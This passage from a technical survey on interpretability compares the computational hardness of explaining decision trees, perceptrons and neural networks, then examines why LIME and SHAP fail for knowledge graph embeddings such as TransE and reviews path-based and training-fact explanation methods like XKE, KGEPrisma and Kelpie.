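The reasons lie in how each model is built. In a perceptron, every feature makes a fixed contribution, so a computer can list the features in order of importance. To find the smallest change, it flips features from the top of the list until the decision changes. To find the smallest sufficient reason, it keeps features from the top until they guarantee the decision. Sorting 1,000 features takes a fraction of a second. But the list doesn't help count the combinations of features that reach the threshold, because the number of possible combinations doubles with each added feature.

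A decision tree sorts all possible applicants into leaves. With ten yes-or-no features, a leaf at depth 3 covers 2⁷ = 128 possible applicants, so a computer can count the approved applicants by adding up the sizes of the approval leaves. To find the smallest change that would reverse a decision, it looks for the leaf with the opposite outcome that differs from the applicant on the fewest answers. It can also check quickly whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason for the decision. But 30 features have more than a billion subsets, and no known algorithm always finds the smallest sufficient one quickly. In a multilayer network, even checking one subset is hard.

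The difference in counting may matter less in practice than it appears from the table. Barceló and colleagues show that an efficient method can approximate the count for a perceptron to any desired accuracy, but that under standard assumptions no efficient method can do this for multilayer networks. If the perceptron's weights are small whole numbers, the exact count can also be computed in reasonable time. For any of the models, a loan officer who only needs to know whether the share of approvals is nearer 30% or 60% can find out from a random sample.

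These classes of problem are too coarse to separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the hard queries are already hard for networks with few layers. Using finer classes, Barceló and colleagues show that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 for the smallest-change query. The result depends on an unproven assumption about those finer classes and on a limit on the number of digits in each weight.

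Barceló and colleagues wanted to see whether a formal measure of interpretability would agree with common beliefs, and they don't claim that theirs is the right definition. On the whole it does agree, since trees and linear models come out ahead of neural networks. But the measure is of little use for judging a particular model. It describes how the computation needed to explain a decision grows, in the worst case, as models get larger, so a tree of depth 3 and a tree with a million leaves belong to the same class. It also doesn't account for how much a person can take in. A computer could quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision by the linear model with 1,000 coefficients, but that reason might list 400 features.

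### Explaining one decision and explaining the whole model

All three queries concern individual decisions. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, asked what happens when an explanation has to cover every decision a model could make. For example, a global sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the outcome for all applicants, so the model can ignore everything else. The results for finding the smallest such set are surprising:

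| Type of model | Smallest sufficient reason for one decision | Smallest sufficient reason for all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy |
| Perceptrons | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Multilayer networks | Harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) | Hard (coNP-complete) |

(In a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample but may take very long to show that there is none.)

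In decision diagrams and multilayer networks, a single decision is harder to explain than the whole model, though in perceptrons it is easier. Bassan and colleagues explain the harder cases by proving that a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason. This reason contains exactly the features that, when flipped alone, can change the decision for at least one applicant. A computer can therefore test the features one at a time, in any order. A single decision, by contrast, may have an exponential number of minimal sufficient reasons, and the computer has to find the smallest of them.

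Perceptrons lose their advantage because a feature's importance can differ between applicants. In the points system, owning a home adds only one point, so it matters only for people who have exactly 4 points without it, such as someone with a job and nothing else. With 1,000 features and arbitrary weights, finding out whether any combination of the other features gives a total at which a given feature matters is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is known to be hard.

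Even for one type of model, whether local or global explanations are easier to compute depends on the query. A multilayer network is easier to explain globally if one wants the smallest sufficient reason, but locally if one wants to know whether a feature is necessary. A computer can check whether a feature is necessary to one decision by flipping it and running the network again. To check whether the feature is necessary to all decisions, the computer would have to show that flipping it changes every one of them, which is hard.

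Combining models can also reverse their order of interpretability. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied ensembles, in which several models vote on the decision. The smallest change that would alter the decision, or the smallest sufficient reason for it, is easy to find for one linear model but hard to find for an ensemble of two. This is probably because a feature can matter a lot to one model and little to the other, so no single ranking of features by importance works for both. However, several kinds of explanation remain easy to find for small ensembles of decision trees.

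The number of trees matters more than their size. Three trees with eight leaves each have 8³ = 512 combinations of leaves, which a computer can check one by one. A hundred such trees have about 10⁹⁰. Bassan and colleagues show that large ensembles stay hard to explain even when every tree has a small fixed size. This may help with the dispute between Gambhir and colleagues and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues over where tree ensembles belong, because neither group sets a number of trees, and that number makes a large difference, at least for a computer.

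*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) surveys work on explanations that show which changes to an input would alter a model's output and explanations that show which would not. It reports that the difficulty of computing them varies greatly with the model and the type of explanation, and is often unknown. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), the field has moved towards probabilistic versions of explanations. For example, a set of features might count as a sufficient reason if it preserves the decision for 95% of the possible values of the other features. The first results suggest that relaxing the standard does not make the computation easy in general.

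### A partial order

Some comparisons between models are justified even without a single scale. For a particular user with a list of questions she wants to ask, one model is at least as interpretable as another if she can answer every question at least as easily for the first model. This gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs of models but not others.

On Barceló and colleagues' three queries, with a computer as the user, decision diagrams and perceptrons both rank above multilayer networks. Neither ranks above the other, because each does better on one query. Adding a fourth query could not change this, since each would still do better on one of the original three. In general, adding questions can break a tie or undo a ranking, but it can never rank two models that each do better on a different question. A broader definition of "interpretable" can therefore rank fewer models.

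A short list of questions can give a complete ranking, but the ranking depends on who is asking. If an applicant only asks for the smallest change that would get her the loan, decision diagrams and perceptrons tie. If she instead asks which of her features made the rejection certain, perceptrons rank first. A regulator who asks how many possible applicants with a past default would be approved should prefer a decision diagram. The bank could weight the questions and add up the results, but the weights would reflect whose questions the bank cares about rather than any property of the models.

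The order changes again if a person answers the queries instead of a computer. A linear model with 1,000 coefficients does well on two of the three queries if the applicant has software to answer them, but badly on all three if she has to work by hand. ISO and IEC's definition allows for this by referring to a "given human audience", and NIST recommends tailoring descriptions of a system to the user's role, knowledge and skill.

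This supports part of Krishnan's argument. Anyone who wants to compare models has to say what they want to know, and they may then find a test that answers the question without making the model more transparent. But it doesn't follow that the concept is useless. "Nearby" has a good definition, even though no single list ranks all towns by nearness, because the order depends on where you are. Some rankings also hold for almost everyone. It is hard to think of a user, or a question about a particular decision, for which a deep network would be easier to deal with than a tree of depth 3.

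## Why feature-based explanations do not carry over to knowledge graph embeddings

The loan models compared so far all have named features, such as income and debt. LIME and SHAP, two widely used feature attribution methods, depend on such features because they measure how a model's output changes when its input changes. TransE's prediction about Ana's religion has hardly any input to change, which is the main reason both methods fail on it.

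### LIME and SHAP on a table

Suppose a loan model has two yes-or-no features, A (a steady job) and B (low debt). It gives 20 points to an applicant with both, 14 to one with only the job, 12 to one with only low debt, and 10 to one with neither. An applicant with both wants to know how much each feature contributed to her score.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model around her case in three steps:

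1. Perturb her row by switching off some of its features.
2. Run the loan model on each perturbed row.
3. Fit a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to rows that are closer to hers.

With two features there are only four possible rows. Let her own row have a weight of 1, the rows with one feature switched off 1/2, and the row with neither feature 1/3. The best fit is then:

*score = 8.5 + 6.5 × A + 4.5 × B*

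LIME therefore attributes 6.5 points to her job and 4.5 to her low debt. Its linear model gives her 19.5 points instead of 20 because it has to use one number for the value of a job. In the real model, a job is worth 8 points to someone with low debt but only 4 to someone without it. These attributions also depend on the weights. If the row with neither feature had almost no weight, they would be close to 8 and 6.

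For longer rows, LIME samples the perturbations and limits the number of features in the linear model so that a person can read it. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction made by 1,000 decision trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

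| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 14 − 10 = 4 | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| B, then A | 20 − 12 = 8 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The shares of 6 and 4, plus the 10 points for an applicant with neither feature, add up to her score of 20. With *n* features, the share of feature *i* is a sum over every set *S* of the other features:

*share of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × (output with S and i − output with S)*

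The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. For two features it is always 1/2.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this way of dividing the output meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the model's output, and an absent feature must get nothing. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee the first condition, as the missing half point shows. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, uses LIME's procedure with weights that satisfy all three.

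Most models can't process a row with a missing value, so SHAP averages the output over values that the missing feature might have taken. An older method instead retrained the model on every subset of the features, which means training about a million models for 20 features.

Feature-based explanations can reveal a lot about a model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right 94% of the time on new messages from the same collection, but LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

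LIME can explain a model whose own inputs are unreadable. A text classifier may convert each word into a vector that nobody can interpret, but LIME can still delete the word and run the classifier again. The use of vectors therefore doesn't by itself explain why LIME and SHAP fail on knowledge graph embeddings.

### Applying them to Ana's religion

The query (Ana, religion, ?) contains two identifiers and no features. Replacing Ana's vector with an average one would probably lower the score for "Catholic", but this would only show that the answer depends on whom the query is about. *From Latent to Lucid* (Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) observes that assigning relevance to the vectors of a triple does very little to explain why the model made the prediction.

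The useful evidence is that Ana's parent and spouse are Catholic. If we treated these facts as features and ran the trained TransE model with different combinations of them deleted, Catholic's score would be −0.14 every time, because TransE doesn't use the facts after training. Both methods would therefore give every fact a share of zero. This is correct for the final calculation, but it leaves out the facts' effect on the vectors. According to Wehner and colleagues, the only proper way to measure that effect is to retrain the model without the facts, because training distributes the information throughout the embeddings.

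Even if deleting facts did change the output, a linear surrogate would describe the evidence badly. Knowing that Ben is Ana's parent tells us nothing about her religion unless we also know his. Suppose the facts (Ana, parent, Ben) and (Ben, religion, Catholic) raise Catholic's score by 10 points together but don't change it separately. SHAP gives each fact 5 points, just as it would if each raised the score by 5 points on its own. These values don't show that the evidence is a path through Ben. They also can't be applied to another family because they concern Ben in particular, whereas the rule about parents can, because its variable *y* links the two conditions and can stand for anyone's parent.

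Gusmão and colleagues conclude that a surrogate for a knowledge graph model can't be purely propositional and has to use relational constructs such as Horn rules. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for images. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of the patches in it will explain why.

Missing triples cause another problem. In the bank's table, a 0 under "steady job" means the applicant has no steady job, but in an open-world graph, a missing triple about Ben's religion may only mean that nobody recorded it. A surrogate that treats the gap as a "no" may learn something false. A surrogate also needs negative examples, which the graph doesn't supply. The embedding can label triples as true or false, but someone still has to choose which triples to label. FB13, an extract from Freebase with 75,043 entities and 13 relations, has about 73 billion possible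 triples, and very few are likely to be true.

Finally, link prediction produces a ranking, whereas LIME and SHAP explain a single number. Suppose some change raised Catholic's score from −0.14 to −0.10 and Mormon's from −1.27 to −0.05. Catholic would then rank below Mormon even though its own score had risen. This obstacle is easier to overcome than the others, because the explanation can target the difference between two candidates' scores. Another option is to use the embedding to classify each triple as true or false, but the scores are not probabilities. Bianchi and colleagues note that users have to set a separate threshold for each relation, which is difficult when there are many relations.

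### Rotating the vectors

The formula's numerical inputs are the coordinates of the vectors, and one could give each coordinate a share of the score. But Bianchi and colleagues say it can be hard to describe what a coordinate means, and Gusmão and colleagues question how sensible it would be to explain that "dimension 28" made a triple true.

For TransE with the usual Euclidean distance, the problem goes beyond missing names, because the shares themselves are arbitrary. Take any rotation *R* and apply it to every vector in the model. The distance for a triple becomes:

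*‖R(subject) + R(relation) − R(object)‖ = ‖R(subject + relation − object)‖ = ‖subject + relation − object‖*

The first step holds because rotating vectors and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then rotating the sum. The second holds because rotation doesn't change a vector's length. Every triple therefore keeps its score, so every candidate keeps its rank.

Here are the vectors for Ana's query before and after an anticlockwise rotation of 45 degrees:

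| Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana + religion | (1.2, 0.6) | (0.42, 1.27) |
| Catholic | (1.1, 0.7) | (0.28, 1.27) |
| Mormon | (0.3, 1.5) | (−0.85, 1.27) |
| Gap to Catholic | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.14, 0) |
| Gap to Mormon | (0.9, −0.9) | (1.27, 0) |

Mormon is 1.27 away in both models. Before the rotation, each coordinate contributes 0.81 to the squared distance of 1.62, so each gets half of the attribution. After the rotation, the first coordinate contributes all 1.62 and gets all of the attribution. Both models score every possible triple the same, but someone who read their coordinates would explain Mormon's low rank differently in each.

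Training doesn't favour either version, because the loss depends only on distances, and the rotation preserves both those and the length of each entity's vector. Chance factors such as the random starting values determine which version a developer gets. A coordinate may happen to separate Catholics from Mormons in one trained model, but there is no reason to expect the same coordinate to do so after the next training run.

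The proof depends on which distance TransE uses. Bianchi and colleagues note that TransE can also use the L1 distance, which adds the sizes of the gaps without squaring them. With L1, the rotation would change the distance to Mormon from 1.8 to 1.27, so the two versions would no longer be equivalent.

The argument also doesn't hold as it stands for DistMult, which multiplies the three vectors coordinate by coordinate. Rotating the same vectors by 45 degrees changes Catholic's score from 0.255 to 0.293 and Mormon's from 0.135 to 0.265. Some other changes, such as reversing the sign of one coordinate in every entity's vector, leave DistMult's scores alone, but they don't alter that coordinate's contribution to the score. So the shares in DistMult may not be arbitrary in the way they are in TransE, though a user would still have to work out what each coordinate stands for.

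### Paths as features

Gusmão and colleagues still used a surrogate, but with different features. Their method, XKE, describes each triple by the paths that connect its subject and object. The triple (Ana, religion, Catholic) would have a 1 in the column "parent, religion", because a path with those two links runs from Ana through Ben to Catholic. It would also have a 1 in the column "spouse, religion", because another path runs through Dan.

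To build the table, XKE takes random walks from both entities and joins them where they meet to form paths of up to four links. The embedding then labels each triple true or false. For each relation, XKE trains a logistic regression to predict these labels from the paths. Every path with a positive weight can be read as a weighted Horn rule, like the ones that gave Francis II's religion a score of 0.999.

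The method has two variants, which take paths from different sources. XKE-TRUE finds them in an outside source that it treats as true. In the experiments, this source was the graph used to train the embedding. The resulting explanations connect the embedding's predictions to recorded facts. XKE-PRED finds paths among triples that the embedding predicts to be true, so its explanations show whether the embedding's predictions are consistent with each other.

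Since nobody can check billions of triples, XKE-PRED starts from triples that the embedding accepts. It replaces both entities in each triple with others with similar vectors, and keeps the new triples that the embedding also accepts. On FB13, using five neighbours for each entity (counting the entity itself) produced a graph of 1.67 million triples, compared with 322,000 for XKE-TRUE.

Gusmão and colleagues tested both variants on TransE models of FB13 and NELL186, a graph with 14,463 entities and 186 relations:

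| | FB13, XKE-TRUE | FB13, XKE-PRED | NELL186, XKE-TRUE | NELL186, XKE-PRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 73.26% | 74.36% | 86.55% | 74.94% |
| Triples with at least one path | 54.73% | 37.88% | 50.01% | 45.57% |
| Fidelity on those triples | 80.52% | 85.74% | 87.02% | 83.07% |
| Mean number of rules per explanation | 2.29 | 2.70 | 105.30 | 159.02 |

(The figures for XKE-PRED are for five neighbours, and the last row leaves out explanations with no rules.)

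XKE-TRUE found no path for about half the triples. For these, the logistic regression's only input is a constant for the relation, so it can still predict the embedding's label but can't explain it.

This makes the fidelity of 86.55% on NELL186 less impressive than it looks. If fidelity was 87.02% on the half of the triples with a path, it must have been about 86% on the half without one. The surrogate agrees with the embedding almost as often when it has no path to use, so much of its fidelity may come from how often the embedding classifies triples of each relation as true or false. Paths seem to matter more on FB13, where the same calculation gives a fidelity of about 64% for triples without one.

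XKE-PRED had lower fidelity than XKE-TRUE in most of the tests, even though its paths come from the embedding's own predictions. With seven neighbours on FB13, its graph was about eight times as large as XKE-TRUE's, yet it found paths for a smaller share of triples (41.81%). Gusmão and colleagues think this may be a sign that the embedding's predictions are inconsistent with one another.

The explanation of Francis II's religion through his parents and spouse is sensible, but XKE-PRED's explanation of why Hypatia of Alexandria's profession was "scientist" is absurd. Its only rule, with a weight of 3.746, was that whatever *caused Hypatia's death* was a scientist by profession. Adding the constant of −1.418 gives 2.328, which the logistic function converts to 0.911, so the surrogate, like TransE, classified the triple as true. A user who saw only the prediction would have no reason for concern.

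Other explanations fail because the surrogate and TransE give different answers. The surrogate gave a score of 0.648 to the claim that the film director Guru Dutt was a war correspondent, partly because someone who died of the same cause had that profession. TransE had rejected the triple, so the surrogate's rule can't explain its answer.

When Gusmão and colleagues trained XKE's logistic regression on the graph's own labels instead of TransE's, it judged 90.41% of the NELL186 triples correctly, compared with 86.40% for TransE. In such cases, they recommend using the readable model for both prediction and explanation, without the embedding, which is close to Rudin's position on tabular data. On FB13, however, the readable model judged only 56.62% of triples correctly, compared with 82.55% for TransE. The study tested only whether the models could judge triples true or false, not the harder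 task of ranking all the candidates.

Gusmão and colleagues use Doran and colleagues' definition, under which a system is interpretable if the user can study and understand its mathematics. The FB13 explanations, with two or three short rules each, seem to meet that standard. The NELL186 explanations are more doubtful, since few people would work through 105 rules to understand one prediction. In either case, only the surrogate could be called interpretable, because TransE remains as hard to understand as before.

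### KGEPrisma

XKE uses one surrogate for all the triples of a relation, whereas LIME fits a new one around each prediction. Gusmão and colleagues suggested that local explanations might raise fidelity. Wehner and colleagues describe several later attempts, including one that looks only at an entity's immediate neighbours and so misses longer paths. Their own method, KGEPrisma, combines LIME's local approach with path features. For the prediction (Ana, religion, Catholic), it works as follows:

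1. **Find similar triples.** KGEPrisma joins the vectors of Ana, religion and Catholic end to end, and finds the 40 training triples whose joined vectors are closest.
2. **Make positive and negative pairs.** Suppose (Dan, religion, Catholic) is one of the 40. Dan and Catholic become a positive pair. Replacing one of them with a random entity gives a negative pair, such as Dan and Mormon, as long as the graph doesn't contain that triple.
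3. **List the patterns around each pair.** KGEPrisma follows the links near both entities and replaces the entities along the way with their types. One pattern might be "the subject has a parent who is a person, and that person has the object as their religion". Each pattern becomes a column, and its value is how often it occurs around the pair.
4. **Find the patterns that separate the pairs.** A simple model learns to distinguish positive from negative pairs, with more weight on those closest to Ana's triple.
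5. **Fill in the names.** The best patterns become explanations.

A user can see the result as a general rule, as facts about Ana and Ben, or as an analogy with the same pattern in Dan's family. KGEPrisma finds similar triples by using distances between vectors rather than individual coordinates. Rotating every vector would leave those distances unchanged, so the rotation argument doesn't apply to this method.

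However, the simple model in step 4 learns from labels taken from the graph, whereas a surrogate would normally learn to imitate the embedding's scores. The embedding affects the result only by determining which triples count as similar and how much weight they get. KGEPrisma could therefore find a pattern that is common among Catholic families but that TransE did not learn. Because the graph is incomplete, some of the negative pairs may also be true.

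Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the explanations reflect the embedding. For each test, Wehner and colleagues chose 30 triples that the embedding had ranked first, removed every fact that appeared in the explanations for them, retrained the model from scratch, and measured how far the correct answers fell in the ranking. If the explanations contained the facts that mattered, the mean reciprocal rank should drop from 1 towards 0. They ran the test ten times on each of three graphs: FB15k-237, which comes from Freebase, WN18RR, which links words by meaning, and Kinship, which records the family ties of 104 people. They used the embeddings TransE, DistMult, and ConvE, the last of which scores triples with a small neural network.

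| Graph and model | Nothing removed | Random nearby path removed | KGEPrisma, best version | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
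| Kinship, TransE | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Kinship, DistMult | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Kinship, ConvE | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

(The figures are mean reciprocal ranks after retraining, so lower is better. The first column is below 1 because retraining starts from different random vectors.)

KGEPrisma did best in five of the nine comparisons and tied in one. The table somewhat overstates its performance, because it shows the best of three versions, which use different simple models in step 4. No version was best throughout, and a user would have to choose one in advance. The test also removes every fact in an explanation, so a method that lists more facts can lower the result further. This may partly explain why DistMult's result on FB15k-237 fell to zero.

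On FB15k-237 with TransE, no method did noticeably better than removing a random path. Wehner and colleagues found that most of the triples TransE ranked first on this dataset linked an entity to itself, such as Kansas City to Kansas City. TransE can get these right with a relation vector close to zero, because adding zero to an entity's vector leaves it unchanged. This requires no other facts about the entity, so there may be little for a path to explain.

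The Kinship result for TransE is more worrying. TransE relied mostly on inverse relations, for example by using one kinship term to predict its counterpart in the other direction. Methods that search directly for influential training facts reliably found these inverse relations. KGEPrisma often found other patterns, which gave a sensible reason for the predicted link but were less faithful to the model. Lipton describes this risk for post-hoc explanations in general, and readers who check only whether an explanation makes sense will miss it.

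For example, DistMult predicted that an actor's net worth is measured in US dollars. KGEPrisma explained this prediction by citing three of the actor's films, whose budgets were in dollars, while a rival method used another person nominated for the same award. Wehner and colleagues call the first explanation sensible and the second not. Their judgment is fair as a claim about the world, but it doesn't show which facts DistMult's prediction depended on.

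KGEPrisma is fast because it produces explanations without any retraining. On Kinship it was roughly 50 to 200 times faster than Kelpie, one of the methods that search for influential facts. But it needs the training graph and the embedding's vectors, whereas LIME only needs to run the model. It also slows down for entities with many links, and its explanations are less faithful for embeddings that learn from text as well as the graph.

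### Attribution to training facts

Attribution is still possible for knowledge graph embeddings. The Shapley formula can be applied to facts in the training data instead of input features, but this requires retraining the model for each combination of facts.

Suppose a developer trains TransE four times, varying which of two facts are in the training data, that Ben is Catholic and that Dan is Catholic. Each time, the developer records the reciprocal rank of Catholic in Ana's query. It is 0.1 with neither fact, 0.5 with only Ben's, 0.2 with only Dan's, and 1 with both. Ben's fact raises the reciprocal rank by 0.4 if it is added first and 0.8 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.6. Dan's raises it by 0.1 or 0.5, so its share is 0.3. The two shares and the starting value of 0.1 add up to 1.

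These shares avoid several of the obstacles. They belong to facts that a person can read, measure the facts' effect during training, and explain a rank instead of a score. But they don't show how facts combine into a path. Wehner and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, which used general methods for attributing predictions to training examples to choose which triples an attacker should delete from a knowledge graph. Those triples can also serve as an explanation of the prediction.

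Retraining a model on every combination of two facts takes four runs, but 20 facts would take about a million, so any practical method has to consider fewer combinations or estimate the effect of retraining.

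## Explaining a prediction by the facts it depends on

Shapley values divide the credit for a prediction among all the facts under consideration. A popular alternative is to name a few training triples whose removal would make the model rank the answer lower. This needs fewer retrainings, and the resulting explanation is short enough to read.

### Necessary and sufficient explanations

Lonardi and colleagues define a necessary explanation as the smallest non-empty set of training triples whose removal, followed by retraining, most worsens the predicted triple's rank. For a set of triples *X*:

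*effect of X = rank after retraining without X − original rank*

The smallest explanation is usually not the one with the largest effect, because removing more triples tends to have a larger effect. Lonardi and colleagues therefore treat the search as a trade-off between few triples and a large effect. One explanation beats another only if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on at least one. The explanations that no other beats form the Pareto front.

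In the earlier retraining example, Catholic ranked first for Ana when the training data included both Ben's and Dan's religion. The other runs gave these results:

| Fact removed | Triples | New rank of Catholic | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is Catholic | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Dan is Catholic | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 10 | 9 |

Removing Ben's religion is a better explanation than removing Dan's, because it weakens the prediction more with the same number of triples. Removing both weakens the prediction further but takes more triples, so it is neither better nor worse overall than removing Ben's alone. A user who wants one reason should be shown Ben's religion, and a user who wants a fuller picture should be shown both.

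Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, who introduced the two types of explanation to link prediction, use a simpler target in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2022). They look for the smallest set of facts about the query's entity whose removal puts a different answer first, whether the original answer falls to second place or to tenth.

A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of triples that supports the prediction without the rest. Here the model trains on *X* alone, and the aim is to change the rank as little as possible:

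*effect of X = original rank − rank after training on X alone*

The best possible effect for a prediction that ranks first is zero. Suppose Catholic ranks third after training on the two facts that link Ana to it through Ben, and first after training on all four facts about Ana's family. The effects are −2 and 0, so a user can choose between a two-fact explanation that lowers the rank slightly and a four-fact explanation that keeps it the same.

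These numbers are optimistic, because an embedding can hardly learn anything from so few triples. In TransE, the two facts about Ben require Ana plus "parent" to equal Ben, and Ben plus "religion" to equal Catholic. Ana plus "religion" then equals Catholic minus "parent". That point is close to Catholic only if the "parent" vector is short, and the two triples don't make it short. In the full graph, the model would learn a short "parent" vector from other families whose parents and children share a religion, which would let it use the facts about Ben as evidence about Ana.

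Lonardi and colleagues call this kind of retraining highly impractical. One alternative is to train a graph neural network to imitate the embedding's scores, then retrain only the vectors near the prediction and keep the rest fixed. However, the fixed vectors come from the whole graph, so the explanation doesn't meet the definition's requirement that it work independently of that graph.

### Avoiding a full retraining

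Necessary explanations don't have this problem, but an exact search for them takes a lot of computation. An entity with 20 facts has 6,195 possible explanations of one to four facts, and the search would have to train a new model for each one. *GRAINSACK* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025) describes several explanation methods as versions of one search, which lists possible explanations, estimates the effect of each and chooses the best. The methods differ mainly in which facts they consider and how they estimate the effect.

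Two of them, CRIAGE and Data Poisoning, began as attacks that spoil a prediction by deleting or adding a triple.

Removing a triple from the training data removes its contribution to the loss, so training produces slightly different vectors. CRIAGE estimates the resulting change in the prediction's score with a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve with a straight line near the current values. It can apply the resulting formula to each candidate triple without retraining. The formula suits models that multiply vectors, such as ComplEx, but Rossi and colleagues say it is unclear how to adapt it to others, such as TransE.

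Data Poisoning shifts the subject's vector slightly in the direction that most worsens the prediction. From the training facts about the subject, it then selects the one whose score falls most. In the two-number TransE example, Ana plus "religion" overshoots Catholic by (0.1, −0.1), a distance of 0.14. Adding (0.1, −0.1) to Ana's vector doubles the distance to 0.28. Suppose Ana plus "parent" also missed Ben by (0.1, −0.1), while Ana plus "spouse" missed Dan by (−0.1, 0.1). After the shift, the parent triple fits worse, with a distance of 0.28, and the spouse triple fits perfectly. Data Poisoning would therefore select the parent triple, on the assumption that a fact worsened by the same shift as the prediction moved Ana's vector in a direction that improved the prediction during training.

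Kelpie, which Rossi and colleagues developed, retrains a copy of one entity instead of the whole model. For Ana's religion it works as follows:

1. Keep the 20 facts about Ana whose other entity is closest to Catholic in the graph. Ben is one link away from Catholic, so Ana's link to him probably survives.
2. Train two copies of Ana from random starting vectors, one with all of her facts and one without her link to Ben. Every other vector in the model stays fixed.
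3. Compare the copies. If Catholic ranks first for the full copy and fifth for the other, the estimated effect is 4. Comparing two copies cancels some of the random variation that a comparison with the original Ana would include.
4. If no single fact has a large enough effect (the usual threshold is 5), try sets of two, three and four, starting with those whose members had the largest effects on their own. If no set reaches the threshold, return the best one so far.

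This takes much less computation than full retraining because only one vector changes. It also takes less than computing Shapley values. When Rossi and colleagues replaced Kelpie's search with KernelSHAP, each explanation took hundreds of thousands of these small trainings, compared with dozens or hundreds for Kelpie. However, the estimate leaves out the change in Ben's vector that full retraining without the link to Ana would also have caused.

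The AnyBURL explainer uses rules learned from the graph instead of the embedding. AnyBURL learns Horn rules from paths that it samples from the graph, and gives each rule a confidence, which is roughly the share of cases meeting the rule's conditions in which its conclusion is true. If the rule about parents holds in 800 of the 1,000 cases where its conditions are met, its confidence is 0.8. To explain a prediction, the explainer finds the rules that would lead to it and names a triple used by the rule with the highest confidence. It would therefore explain the same prediction in the same way for TransE and ComplEx, even if the two had learned different things.

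The methods can't all name the same facts. The table shows which of the four facts about Ana's family each one considers, in its basic form:

| Method | Basis of the estimate | Facts it can name | Most triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE | Approximate formula | Ben's and Dan's religion | 1 |
| Data Poisoning | Shifted vector | Ana's links to Ben and Dan | 1 or more, set in advance |
| Kelpie | Retrained copy | Ana's links to Ben and Dan | 4 |
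| AnyBURL explainer | Learned rules | All four | 1 |

Removing either link of a path breaks it, so a method may do well in tests whichever link it names. But a user who reads only that Ben is Ana's parent still has to work out how this relates to her religion. *eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2024) makes this criticism of Kelpie and similar methods. One of its examples is the prediction that chemists make a certain material in the solvent dichloromethane. A single fact about the material explains little. Experts prefer a path, such as one showing that the material appears in the same paper as another material made in that solvent.

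eXpath collects paths of up to three links between the subject and the answer and turns them into rules. It then selects the facts that belong to the most, and the most reliable, rules, and shows the paths beside each fact. Sun and colleagues report that adding eXpath improved explanations by about 20% on two measures and cut the time by 61.4% compared with the best existing method. Paths were not always better. In sparser graphs, single links sometimes scored higher, so they suggest keeping whichever explanation does better.

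### Transferring facts to other entities

Kelpie gives Ana's facts to other entities and checks whether the model then makes the same prediction about them. This substitutes for a direct test of sufficiency, which would require training on a handful of triples.

For instance, Kelpie might choose a woman called Eva, for whom Catholic ranks 21st, and add the triple (Eva, parent, Ben). If Catholic rises to third for her, the effect is the share of the possible improvement:

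*(21 − 3) / (21 − 1) = 0.9*

Kelpie averages this share over ten random entities, with a target of at least 0.9. In one of Rossi and colleagues' cases, the model had predicted that the actor Utpal Dutt was Indian. The other methods selected only the fact that he was married, and adding that fact to other people did not lead the model to predict that they were Indian. Kelpie selected his residence in Kolkata, his Hindu faith and his Indian and Bengali ethnicity, and adding these facts did lead to that prediction.

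Results varied widely by model and graph. With ComplEx, Kelpie's explanations converted 83% of the other entities on WN18RR but only 38% on FB15k-237. With TransE on YAGO3-10, a graph of facts about people, places and other things, they converted under 5%. Rossi and colleagues attribute this to TransE itself, which had learned too little about that graph to have many patterns to transfer.

These explanations were usually shorter than the necessary ones, as expected if the evidence is redundant. Stopping the model from predicting "Catholic" for Ana may require removing the facts about both her parent and her spouse, whereas adding either fact to Eva could be enough to produce the same prediction for her.

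However, a set of facts that transfers well is not always sufficient by the original definition. Lonardi and colleagues illustrate this with the prediction that Paris is a city in Europe. A sufficient explanation consists of three facts in the graph: Paris is located in Île-de-France, Île-de-France in France, and France in Europe. But Kelpie can transfer only facts that mention Paris, so it returns just the first. If we add the fact that Los Angeles is in Île-de-France, the model may predict that Los Angeles is in Europe, because the other two facts are still in the graph. A reader who doesn't know where Île-de-France is would need to be given those two facts as well.

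### Why most predictions survive
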